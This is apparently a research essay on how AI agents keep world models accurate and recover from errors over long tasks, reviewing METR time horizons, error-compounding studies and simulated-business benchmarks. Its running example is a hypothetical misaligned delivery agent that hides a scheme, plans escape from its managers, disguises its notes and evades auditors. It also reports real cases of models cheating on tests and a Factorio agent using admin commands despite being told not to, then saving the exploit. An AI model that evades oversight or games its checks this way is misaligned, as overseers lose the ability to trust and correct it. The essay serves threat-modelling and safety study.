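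The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing models. The higher figure is at least as relevant to what an agent could do in practice, because a company would normally give its agent the best software available. Together, the scores are good evidence that AI systems can learn unfamiliar rules by acting. They also suggest that good records may matter as much as good reasoning for keeping a world model current.

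Learning the rules of a new game is still easier than noticing that familiar rules have changed. The player knows from the start that it does not understand the game, whereas the delivery agent has years of records of how the network behaves. The games also give immediate feedback, and a player can restart a level. Their designers do not rewrite the rules in response to the player's success, as the agent's managers might.

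### What a better test would measure

Researchers could test whether a world model survives a change the agent itself causes by using a simulated delivery network whose true rules they know. The agent would run the network until its predictions were accurate. It could then introduce the scan bonus, which would change drivers' behavior without any announcement. The researchers would compare the agent's expectations with the true probabilities, both for the actions it took and for those it considered and rejected. For rejected actions, they could replay saved states, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with Freeciv.

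A second copy of the agent would work in an identical network where the company introduced the same bonus on the same day. If only the first copy's model remained accurate, the agent's knowledge of its own actions would have helped it. If the first copy did worse, it might have kept the assumptions behind its plan. The researchers would need this comparison to separate the effect of causing the change from the difficulty of the new network.

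The error on the day after the change would be less informative than how it developed. A useful test would record how many decisions the agent needed before its predictions were accurate again, and how much harm it did to its own goal in the meantime. An agent that recovers in a week can survive many changes, but not if it signs an irreversible contract on the second day. An average over all predictions could also hide the failure that matters, so the researchers would have to report separately on the steps that every successful plan must pass through, including rare events such as an audit. (Errors that build up when an agent uses its own predictions as the starting point for further ones need a separate measurement.)

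If the agent did badly, the researchers could give it the correct new rules and let it try again. Improvement would show that its world model had been at fault, while continued failure would suggest poor planning. The researchers would also have to be careful when asking for predictions, because a question about early scans might alert the agent to a change it had missed, and a misaligned agent might have reasons to answer falsely. They could avoid some of this difficulty by using the method from Richens and colleagues' proof, in which they would offer the agent a choice between two goals, each achievable under different rules, and infer what it expects from the one it pursues.

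## Do small errors add up, or can the agent correct them?

Even with an accurate world model, the delivery agent will sometimes mistype a price, misread a contract or send stock to the wrong depot. Suppose its warehouse move takes 500 steps, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error that ruins the plan. The chance of completing the move is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

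Now suppose that the agent notices and repairs 95 per cent of its errors before they do lasting harm. Only 0.05 per cent of steps then ruin the plan, and the chance of success rises to 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. In general, if an agent makes an error with probability e at each of n steps and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of success is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

The dispute is therefore mostly about r, which depends on how many errors the agent detects and how many of those it can still repair. Irreversible errors limit how high r can be. If a fifth of the agent's errors are irreversible, such as giving up the lease on the only suitable site, and it repairs 95 per cent of the rest, its chance of success falls from 78 to 30 per cent. A careful agent would check irreversible steps several times before taking them. But if a misaligned agent is hiding a scheme, a mistake that exposes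 the scheme may also be irreversible.

The formula also fails if errors are not independent. Suppose nine plans in ten contain no errors, while in the tenth every step has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal one. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but about 90 per cent of the plans succeed. But dependent errors can also do more harm than independent ones. If the agent records the wrong opening hours for a depot, it may repeat the mistake in a hundred later decisions, and it will not find the mistake by checking those decisions against the same record.

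### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

An agent that learns by copying a teacher is prone to errors of this dependent kind. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the length of its task. If the imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations its teacher visited, its expected number of errors over T steps can be as high as about εT². An early mistake may take it into a situation the teacher never faced, as when a learner driver who has only watched good driving drifts toward the edge of the road. The imitator has no examples of how to recover, so it may go wrong at every remaining step.

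With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, for example, εT² is 100. Doubling the task to 2,000 steps raises it to 400.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed how feedback removes much of this growth. The learner acts, the teacher says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. The total loss is then roughly uεT, where u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. If mistakes are easy to recover from, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task, but if one mistake can spoil everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the loss again grows with T².

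Language models first learn by imitating human text, so they have a version of this problem, which researchers call exposure bias. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces one remedy to a 2015 proposal to train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. A model trained this way encounters its own mistakes and can learn to correct them. Developers now use reinforcement learning widely, which is a reason to doubt that errors in current agents grow with the square of the horizon. But the agent gets this feedback only on situations it reaches during training. In a reorganised delivery network, no teacher knows the right answer, so the agent has to rely on whatever feedback the network provides.

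Errors can also build up when an agent plans with a learned world model. The agent predicts the result of one action, treats the prediction as the new situation, and predicts again, so errors in one step of this simulated sequence, or rollout, carry into the next. To limit this, Michael Janner and colleagues used many short rollouts in a 2019 study of simulated walking and running robots, starting each one from a situation the robot had actually been in. Even single-step rollouts helped the robots learn faster. The delivery agent could likewise simulate tomorrow's van rounds from tonight's actual stock, instead of simulating the whole year from January.

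Short rollouts limit the damage from a faulty model, but an agent can't use them to predict how a warehouse will perform after nine months of building work. For that, it needs a longer forecast, which chaos could make inaccurate even if its model were exact, or a general estimate of which situations tend to turn out well. It also needs to correct the model itself. *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats this as a separate ability, beyond predicting one step or simulating many. An agent with this ability collects new evidence when its predictions keep failing and revises its model, instead of only replanning with the old one.

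### Does an AI agent have a half-life?

The best-known evidence about long tasks comes from METR, which has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, not by how long the agent runs. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths.

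The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve with every additional 50% horizon:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

If an agent fails at a constant rate, a 50% chance of completing Monday's work means a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, also shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had then tested, the measured horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter.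 Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given how noisy the data were.

Ord read the pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that the agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time.

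In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

in which s sets the timescale and k determines how the risk of failure changes. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. This suggested that an agent that had survived the early part of a task became less likely to fail, which would be good news for anyone relying on long plans.

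That reading has a serious flaw, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and an agent's success rate halves every hour on the hard ones and every ten hours on the easy ones. The agent fails 28 per cent of all tasks in the first hour, but only 7 per cent of the tasks that remain in the tenth. The risk seems to fall because almost all the remaining tasks are easy, although the hourly risk on each task has not changed.

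Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises during each task, however many tasks METR adds. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Under Zhao's assumptions, the chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. That is twice as long if the risk is constant (k = 1) and less than twice as long if it rises (k > 1).

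When Zhao applied this to METR's public data, no model showed a clearly falling risk. In the older of two data sets, the five most capable models all showed signs of a rising risk. The newer data gave mixed results, and the signs of a rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed. The analysis also has to assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which the data cannot confirm. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. It is a reason not to be confident that the risk falls, but it is weaker evidence that the risk rises.

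Longer tasks may also be harder. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's duration like a chess opponent's rating, with the agent "losing" more often to longer tasks because they are harder. This model fits the data about as well as a constant failure rate does. A month-long negotiation may require more skill than thirty one-day negotiations. If so, an agent could fail at long tasks without accumulating small errors.

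Zhao also cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. So at its 50% horizon, an agent may reliably complete half the tasks and reliably fail the rest, rather than have an even chance at each. Retrying would do little on the tasks it reliably fails, but an agent that could identify those tasks in advance could plan around them.

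### Models that see their own mistakes

Researchers have to look at individual steps to find out whether errors cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple task that required no planning. Each model received a list of common five-letter words paired with numbers. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

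All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. The models also became less accurate on each turn as they went on, whereas people usually improve with practice.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced some of a model's answers in the record of earlier turns with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Very large models did well with a long record if it was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

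Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did not show this effect. In tests of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The second is that the models did not refer back to their previous answers. The second explanation would give less reason to expect the delivery agent to avoid the effect. A model can safely ignore its old answers if it can recalculate the total from scratch, but an agent halfway through a warehouse move has to know which contracts it has already signed.

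Telling models to check their work did not reliably help. Some improved at first but then ran out of room in their context windows, because checking made every turn longer. The reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped more, but this works only if the model needs nothing from the older turns.

The running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts at more realistic ones. They judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 per cent on a simulated shopping site and 48 per cent in a simulated household. These figures are rough, and they come from the researchers who proposed the effect.

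The study's main argument is optimistic, that improvements which look negligible on a short test can make a large difference on a long task. If a model has a constant success rate p per step and never corrects itself, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases this from about 69 steps to 693.

### Documents damaged by repeated editing

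Reasoning models can still do cumulative damage when nothing alerts them to an error. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They asked each model to make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merging them back. A perfect editor would restore the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without needing a correct answer for every edit.

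After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the 19 models had lost or corrupted half of the content on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had damaged about a quarter. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models tended to corrupt it, which is harder for a user to notice.

About 80 per cent of the damage came from occasional severe failures, in which a document lost at least a tenth of its score in one round trip, rather than from many small errors. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 55 per cent of its runs. The simple formula, which assumes a constant rate of loss, overestimates the damage here. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 per cent after the first round trip, and if it had kept losing content at that rate, it would have ended at about 56 per cent. It ended at 71.5 per cent. In a longer test of 100 edits, the losses slowed further, but its score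 still fell below 60 per cent.

Giving models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code made the results slightly worse. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing, and it was the only field in which most models met the researchers' standard of 98 per cent.

The experiment gave the models little chance to catch their mistakes. Each edit was made in a new session, and the model reversing an edit could not compare its work with the original. Laban told IT Brew that the test is a deliberate stress test of this type of work and does not reflect business outcomes. The results show what happens when r is close to zero, and a delivery agent with backups and daily stock counts would do better. Models are also improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored 14.7 per cent in the test.

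### Where corrections come from

An agent can correct its errors more easily when something outside it exposes them. Chen and colleagues' survey of long tasks cites evidence that self-correction does not reliably improve a model's reasoning without such outside feedback. A crash exposes a programming error at once, but a badly worded contract may go unnoticed until a carrier sends an unexpected bill.

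The software around a model determines much of the information the model receives. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define control lag as the number of steps between detecting a fault and getting a correction to the model. During that lag, the agent keeps acting on false information. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of problems on a difficult coding test with one set of software and 55.4 per cent with another.

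The evidence from Zhang and colleagues means that nobody can calculate r for a model alone, because error recovery depends partly on this software. Better logs, tests and backups would raise r for a misaligned agent as much as for an aligned one. But Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that error recovery is a property of the software and not of the model, since the reasoning models in Sinha's experiment resisted their earlier errors without any change of software.

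### METR's time horizons and their limits

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Time horizons have since become much longer. The estimates below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except those for the last two models, which come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

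| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 to more than 270 hours |

The recent figures are very uncertain because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the models. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR (2026) also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends so heavily on how METR detects and treats these attempts that METR does not consider any of the resulting values reliable.

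The 80% horizons are shorter than the 50% horizons, and the 99% horizons are almost unknown. Ord points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. A company might accept an agent that completes half of its software tasks, because someone can throw away the failures. An agent planning to escape its managers' control may get only one attempt, so its horizon at high reliability matters more.

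METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Models continued to improve rapidly but were weaker on judgement than on coding. Models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. When a task depends on judgement, an agent has no test to reveal its errors, so it is likely to detect fewer of them.

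### Tasks that start fresh

Most of METR's tasks are well defined and self-contained, but Lee notes that real work often involves other people and changing goals. Ord adds that METR's original tasks involved no other agents and set few limits on resources. An agent starts each task with a clean set of files. If it puts a mistake in a file, the mistake stays there until the agent finds it, and nobody exploits it in the meantime. But if the delivery agent sets a driver's bonus wrongly, drivers may start to exploit the error within days.

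These conditions could also make agents look worse than they would be in practice. A test usually judges one final submission, while a business gets daily results and can apologise, pay a refund and try again. Many mistakes in a delivery network are cheap to reverse.

In a changed network, however, the agent would probably make more errors because its habits came from the old network, and it would miss more of them because its checks did too. A check that counts scans stops detecting late parcels once drivers scan early. If the agent's error rate rose from 1 to 3 per cent and its repair rate fell from 95 to 80 per cent, its chance of completing 500 steps would fall from 78 to about 5 per cent. If it rebuilt its checks within 50 steps and got its repair rate back to 95 per cent, its chance would be 38 per cent, even if its error rate stayed at 3 per cent.

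## Does acting on the world make it harder for the agent to predict?

A storm or a new law could put the delivery agent's habits and checks out of date, just as its own reorganisation of the network could. But a change the agent makes itself differs in two ways. The network may change again whenever the agent acts on a new prediction, so the agent has to learn about something that keeps responding to it. On the other hand, the agent knows what it changed and when, and can choose changes that make the network easier to predict.

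### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike drew attention to self-induced distribution shift, which they called "auto-induced distributional shift". One of their examples was a content recommender. Its recommendations can change users' tastes or drive some users away, although designers often assume that tastes don't depend on the system. The system then learns from the users who remain. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could therefore improve its score either by learning more about its users or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict.

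Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning systems would give up immediate reward for more reward later. They gave each system a choice in which the action with the higher immediate reward reduced the reward available at the next step. A system that cares only about immediate reward should take that action every time. Some systems learned not to, particularly when a second layer of training favoured copies that had done well over a longer period. Moving the systems between environments, so that none faced the results of its own actions, prevented this. Developers who reward a delivery agent one day at a time therefore can't assume that it will ignore how today's actions affect tomorrow's score.

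In the same year, Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they are about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes a default more likely.

Suppose the delivery agent forecasts how many thousand parcels a town will order each day, and hires enough vans to carry them. Faster delivery attracts more orders, so a forecast of θ leads to a true average of

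10 + εθ,

where ε measures how strongly the town responds. The agent starts with a forecast of 0, observes the average that results, uses that as its next forecast, and repeats.

| Times retrained | Forecast if ε = 0.5 | Forecast if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

When ε is 0.5, each round halves the distance to 20, where the forecast and the outcome agree. When ε is 1.2, each increase is 1.2 times the one before, and the forecast is always lower than the orders that result from it. A real town would run out of customers long before it ordered 260,000 parcels a day, but by then the agent would have hired far too many vans.

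Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Retraining settles down if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can move for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and β is the fastest the loss's slope can change as the model or the data change. In the parcel example, γ and β both equal 1 if the loss is half the squared error, so retraining settles down when ε is below 1.

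A model that has stopped changing is the best one for the world it helped create, but a different model might have led to a better world. If the agent forecasts no orders from a village and sends no vans there, the village orders nothing and the forecast is correct. The agent would have no reason to revise it, even though serving the village might have been profitable.

The theorem describes a system that retrains without accounting for its own influence. An agent that models its influence can do much better. In the example, forecasts of 0 and 10 led to averages of 10 and 15, so the agent can infer that ε is (15 − 10)/(10 − 0), or 0.5. It can then calculate the stable forecast directly, as 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. If ε is 1.2, the same formula gives −50, so no positive forecast will be right, and the agent should limit orders or raise prices instead of retraining again. Real orders vary from day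 to day, and a town's response rarely follows a straight line, so the agent would need more than two observations. But whether its influence makes the town unpredictable depends largely on whether it learns how the town responds.

### Making the surroundings easier to predict

Changing an environment can make simple predictions good enough to act on. Many factory robots work well with little information about the factory because engineers place each part in the same position, so a robot can repeat one movement thousands of times. Standard shipping containers let one type of crane load almost any cargo. The delivery agent could replace doorstep deliveries with lockers, so that a van's round no longer depended on who was at home.

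The agent could also learn more from a change it made itself than from one somebody else made. If it installed lockers in half its towns, chosen at random, it could measure their effect by comparing those towns with the rest. But it couldn't easily separate the effects of a rival's price cut and a strike that happened in the same week.

This advantage has limits. The agent knows what it did but not everything that followed. For example, it may not know that the drivers are responding to a bonus by scanning parcels early. Its choices also determine what it observes. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that an agent that explores badly can restrict the evidence available for its later learning. If the delivery agent installs lockers everywhere at once, it loses its best evidence about whether doorstep deliveries would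 have worked better.

Some AI agents have made their later work easier in a simulated business. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a start-up for a simulated year, three times. Each company began with $200,000, accepted contracts from clients and assigned them to employees. Completing a contract on time increased that client's trust and slightly reduced other clients' trust. Greater trust reduced the work needed on a client's later contracts by up to half.

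The best models concentrated on one or two clients early and had pulled ahead within about 60 simulated days. Three models finished with more than $1 million on average, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million. Models that spread their work across many clients never reduced their workload much, while their payroll kept growing. Seven of the 12 models finished with less than their starting capital on average.

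The designers built in this opportunity for agents to find, and the simulation's rules stayed fixed. The results therefore show that some agents can simplify their work when a way to do so exists. Inventing the shipping container is much harder and also requires ports, shipping companies and lorry makers to agree on a size.

Agents can also simplify their surroundings by making tools. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Prime Agent is software that lets a model keep programs and results in working memory. With it, Kimi K3 wrote one function and used it for about ninety trial experiments and all 19 of its confirmed records. With its developer's own software, Kimi K3 wrote no similar tool and edited files directly. However, the choice of software made little difference to the final records compared with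 random variation between runs.

### Running a business for a simulated year

Tests that reset the environment before each task hide the effects of earlier actions. Meinert and colleagues point out that a reset can replace used-up resources, undo an agent's changes and rescue it from a bad position. *CRONOS* (2026), a test in which a robot performs a series of tasks at the same table, treats the scene as unrecoverable if an object has fallen off the table or out of reach. Some of its methods then reset the scene. Another has the robot learn to put objects back itself, which takes up some of its practice time. A company that has sold its only suitable warehouse can't count on a reset or on being able to undo the sale itself.

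*Vending-Bench* (2025) was an early test without such resets. Language models ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job was simple, but performance often deteriorated over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. However, every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly linked to when the model's context window filled up, so lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

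Those models are now old, and the tests have become more demanding. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and its Arena version adds competing agents, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026) examines how performance changes over time and with the size of a vending business, and traces that performance to individual sites.

The most detailed evidence about newer models comes from *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), in which agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days and could act every 12 hours. The agents chose from 98,843 real products, set prices and managed their cash, while demand followed a year of actual sales records. The shop had to buy the product immediately for each order, but a refund or a bad review might come much later. Both lowered the shop's rating, which reduced demand for everything it sold.

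Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two kinds of agent software, three times each. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, finished with average assets of about 59,500 yuan. Three people who had never run an online shop averaged about 217,600 yuan. Six of the 16 combinations finished below a simple fixed-rule program. The beginners did much better in the same market, so its unpredictability cannot explain most of the gap.

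Many agents gradually stopped managing the shop. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes used 62 per cent of its chances to act at the start of the year and 37 per cent by the end. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, although it still had moves available, and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and it cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

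As with the village that gets no vans, poor results in these runs can seem to confirm the belief that caused them, because an idle shop is unlikely to recover and a shop with three products will sell little. The agents corrected other mistakes, but slowly. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the year as ending on day 285 and stopped replacing products. It discovered the error only when the simulation continued past that date.

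GPT-5.6 Sol with the simpler software stayed active throughout. It acted in at least 99.4 per cent of its periods in every 30-day stretch, and its three runs ended with similar results. It still finished with less than a fifth of the human average, so staying active was not enough to match human performance. Across all combinations of model and software, those that used their tools more and tried more new products tended to finish with more money, but this correlation does not show that activity caused the difference.

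### Analyses built on earlier analyses

An agent's environment also includes the files and calculations it has produced. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 tasks built from public data-analysis notebooks, with 2,225 requests in total, or about 33 per task. In one task, an agent ranks markets for Netflix. Request 24 is about the current top markets, but the agent must use the scores from request 12, before it applied a penalty. The agent's files and variables stay in place between requests, so an early mistake can affect many later answers.

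The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.45 per cent. Accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Part of the drop is probably because requests to revise, restore or combine earlier results are harder and can't come at the beginning. But accumulated mistakes seem to have mattered too, since 52 to 69 per cent of errors, depending on the model, were classified as coming from the handling of earlier work. In the largest group of these, the model did the current step correctly but relied on an earlier result that was wrong.

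The agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than at the start. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents explored the data early on and then relied on what they had built, so they checked less and were less likely to find old errors. Making an agent take more steps would not necessarily solve this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170 steps per task and was less accurate than Gemini, which averaged 118.

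Xu and colleagues then cleared each agent's programming environment once during a task. The agent lost its variables and intermediate results but kept the conversation, so it could reconstruct what it needed. Agents that scored below 70 per cent on the later requests without a reset did slightly better with one, while those that scored above 70 per cent did much worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset can remove accumulated errors but also destroys useful work.

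Chance may explain part of this pattern, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores in the runs without a reset. An unusually good or bad run tends to be followed by a more typical one, even without a reset. Repeating the runs without a reset would show how much of the difference comes from this effect. An agent in the middle of a task would also have trouble using the result, because it would need to know whether its own work was already badly wrong.

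### Seven days in Factorio

Factorio is a game in which players mine materials and build increasingly complicated factories. Karten and colleagues had Anthropic's Sonnet 5 play it for seven days using the Prime Agent software. The main agent created 633 helper agents, with no more than seven active at once. Together they completed 24 of the game's 196 technologies. When the run ended, they were 71 per cent of the way through another and showed no sign of stalling.

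Early in the run, a destructive reset of the game world reduced the number of completed technologies from five to one. The agent recovered and eventually made many times more progress than it had before the reset. The software stores a model's history, notes and reusable programs separately from the game, which presumably helped. Karten and colleagues nevertheless say that the model handled irreversible actions poorly. This was also a single run. The rules of the game did not change, so the agent could rebuild with methods that had already worked. The delivery agent would recover less easily if its drivers had left and no longer trusted it.

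In another Factorio run, the agent found administrative commands that let it place materials directly into machines. It used them despite repeated prompts not to cheat, and saved the method as a skill. Karten and colleagues treat this as the central safety failure of letting agents refine their own methods, because the software preserved the exploit along with useful skills.

The shortcut also simplified the agent's surroundings, because an agent that can create materials at will has much less need to predict how its mines and conveyor belts will perform. The delivery agent would have a similar shortcut if it could write scans directly into the company's database. The recorded rate would then no longer depend on drivers, roads or weather, and the agent could predict it almost perfectly until someone checked whether the packages had arrived. A misaligned goal can therefore be easier to pursue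 in a changed world than the intended goal, if the agent can control the measurement.

### When earlier work helps

In *No Reset*, Romain Froger and colleagues tested persistence more broadly. They turned GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests made up of separate tasks, into sequences in which conversations, memories and files carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in a sequence, according to a news report by Voss (2026), *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. Voss also reports that training agents on whole sequences with reinforcement learning made them more reliable, even on types of task not included in the training, but gives no figures for either effect. If the results hold up, some of this unreliability comes from how developers train agents and may not last.

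Persistence had a more favourable effect in a study of machine-learning research. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of three to five related problems, usually allowing 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while another started each problem afresh.

Qin and colleagues measured efficiency by averaging the score of the best solution found so far over the whole time limit. An agent that reached a score of 80 after 10 of its 30 minutes and made no further progress would have an efficiency of 80 × 20/30, or about 53. If it reached 80 after five minutes, its efficiency would be about 67. Keeping earlier work raised the efficiency of all five agents, by amounts ranging from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3.

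Most of the persistent agents' advantage came from producing a first working solution sooner, and it shrank as the other agents caught up. Their average lead was 24.0 points after a quarter of the time but only 1.2 at the deadline. Sonnet 4.6's final result was 7.6 points better, while the other models' results changed by less than one point in either direction. After Qin and colleagues allowed for the speed and quality of the first solution, no persistent agent had an advantage in improving on it. Most of these comparisons use a single pair of runs per problem series.

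Qin and colleagues also tested notes separately, by giving fresh agents summaries written during earlier problems. The agents did not consistently do better with relevant summaries than with summaries from an unrelated series. In one case, very specific notes led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of model. Past experience can therefore limit an agent's search as well as speed it up.

These results are consistent with those from MerchantBench and LongDS-Bench because different things carried over. Qin's agents kept useful code and experience, but their mistakes on one problem did not alter the data for the next. The shop agents' low ratings and lost sales continued to affect them. The delivery agent would keep its experience and also face the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

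Free exploration may provide useful experience too. UA.News' *AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration* describes an experiment in which 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours on a simulated island without an assigned goal. Six of them discovered they could throw a block further by releasing it during a jump. The agents generally did better on later tasks there than identical models that had never visited the island. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the advantage was found in a world whose rules stayed the same.

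AI agents have also completed long projects outside simulations. They ported Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Later parts of the port had to work with the parts already converted, so the agents were building on their own changes. But they had an unusually clear target, because the new program had to do what the original did, and the engineer could step in when the work went wrong. The project is good evidence that agents can keep working effectively while making extensive changes if they have a reference and a supervisor, but we can't tell from it how they would do without them.

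### Where the agents got their corrections

The agents did best where external feedback quickly exposed their mistakes. In Qin's study, they could test each solution on sample data. Factorio showed whether a technology was complete. In LongDS-Bench, agents received the next request whether or not their last answer was right, and they often built on their errors. The shop agents could see their bank balance fall, but they could not tell from it which belief was wrong.

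None of these tests fully reproduces the problem that Perdomo and colleagues describe, because the underlying rules do not change in response to the agent. In MerchantBench, supplier problems end after a set time, and the sales records behind demand are fixed in advance. The store rating responds to the agent's choices, but always by the same formula. Agents therefore have to cope with new situations but not with new rules. (Changes that other people or agents make on purpose raise further difficulties.)

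Good records matter in either case. In YC-Bench (He et al.), agents could see only their last 20 turns and had to write down anything else they wanted to keep. Use of these notes was the strongest predictor of success. Agents that failed to record which clients had caused trouble could repeat the same costly mistake.

If the delivery agent needs notes to keep a scheme going for a year, it has to store them somewhere, and the company may be able to read them. Karten and colleagues' agent saved its cheating method among its ordinary skills, where the researchers found it. A more careful agent might disguise its notes or leave out the reasons for its actions, but it would then risk misunderstanding its own notes months later.

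## What if others change the world against it?

An agent that copes well with accidents can still cope badly with an opponent, because an opponent can look for the change that would hurt the agent's plans most. Suppose a company suspects its delivery agent, whose scheme relies on staff at one of 20 depots scanning parcels early. A storm that closes one depot at random has a 5 per cent chance of stopping the scheme, while an auditor who works out which depot matters can stop it for certain. If the agent recruits a second depot as a backup, two random closures would hit both only once in 190 times, but an auditor who knows about both can still close them.

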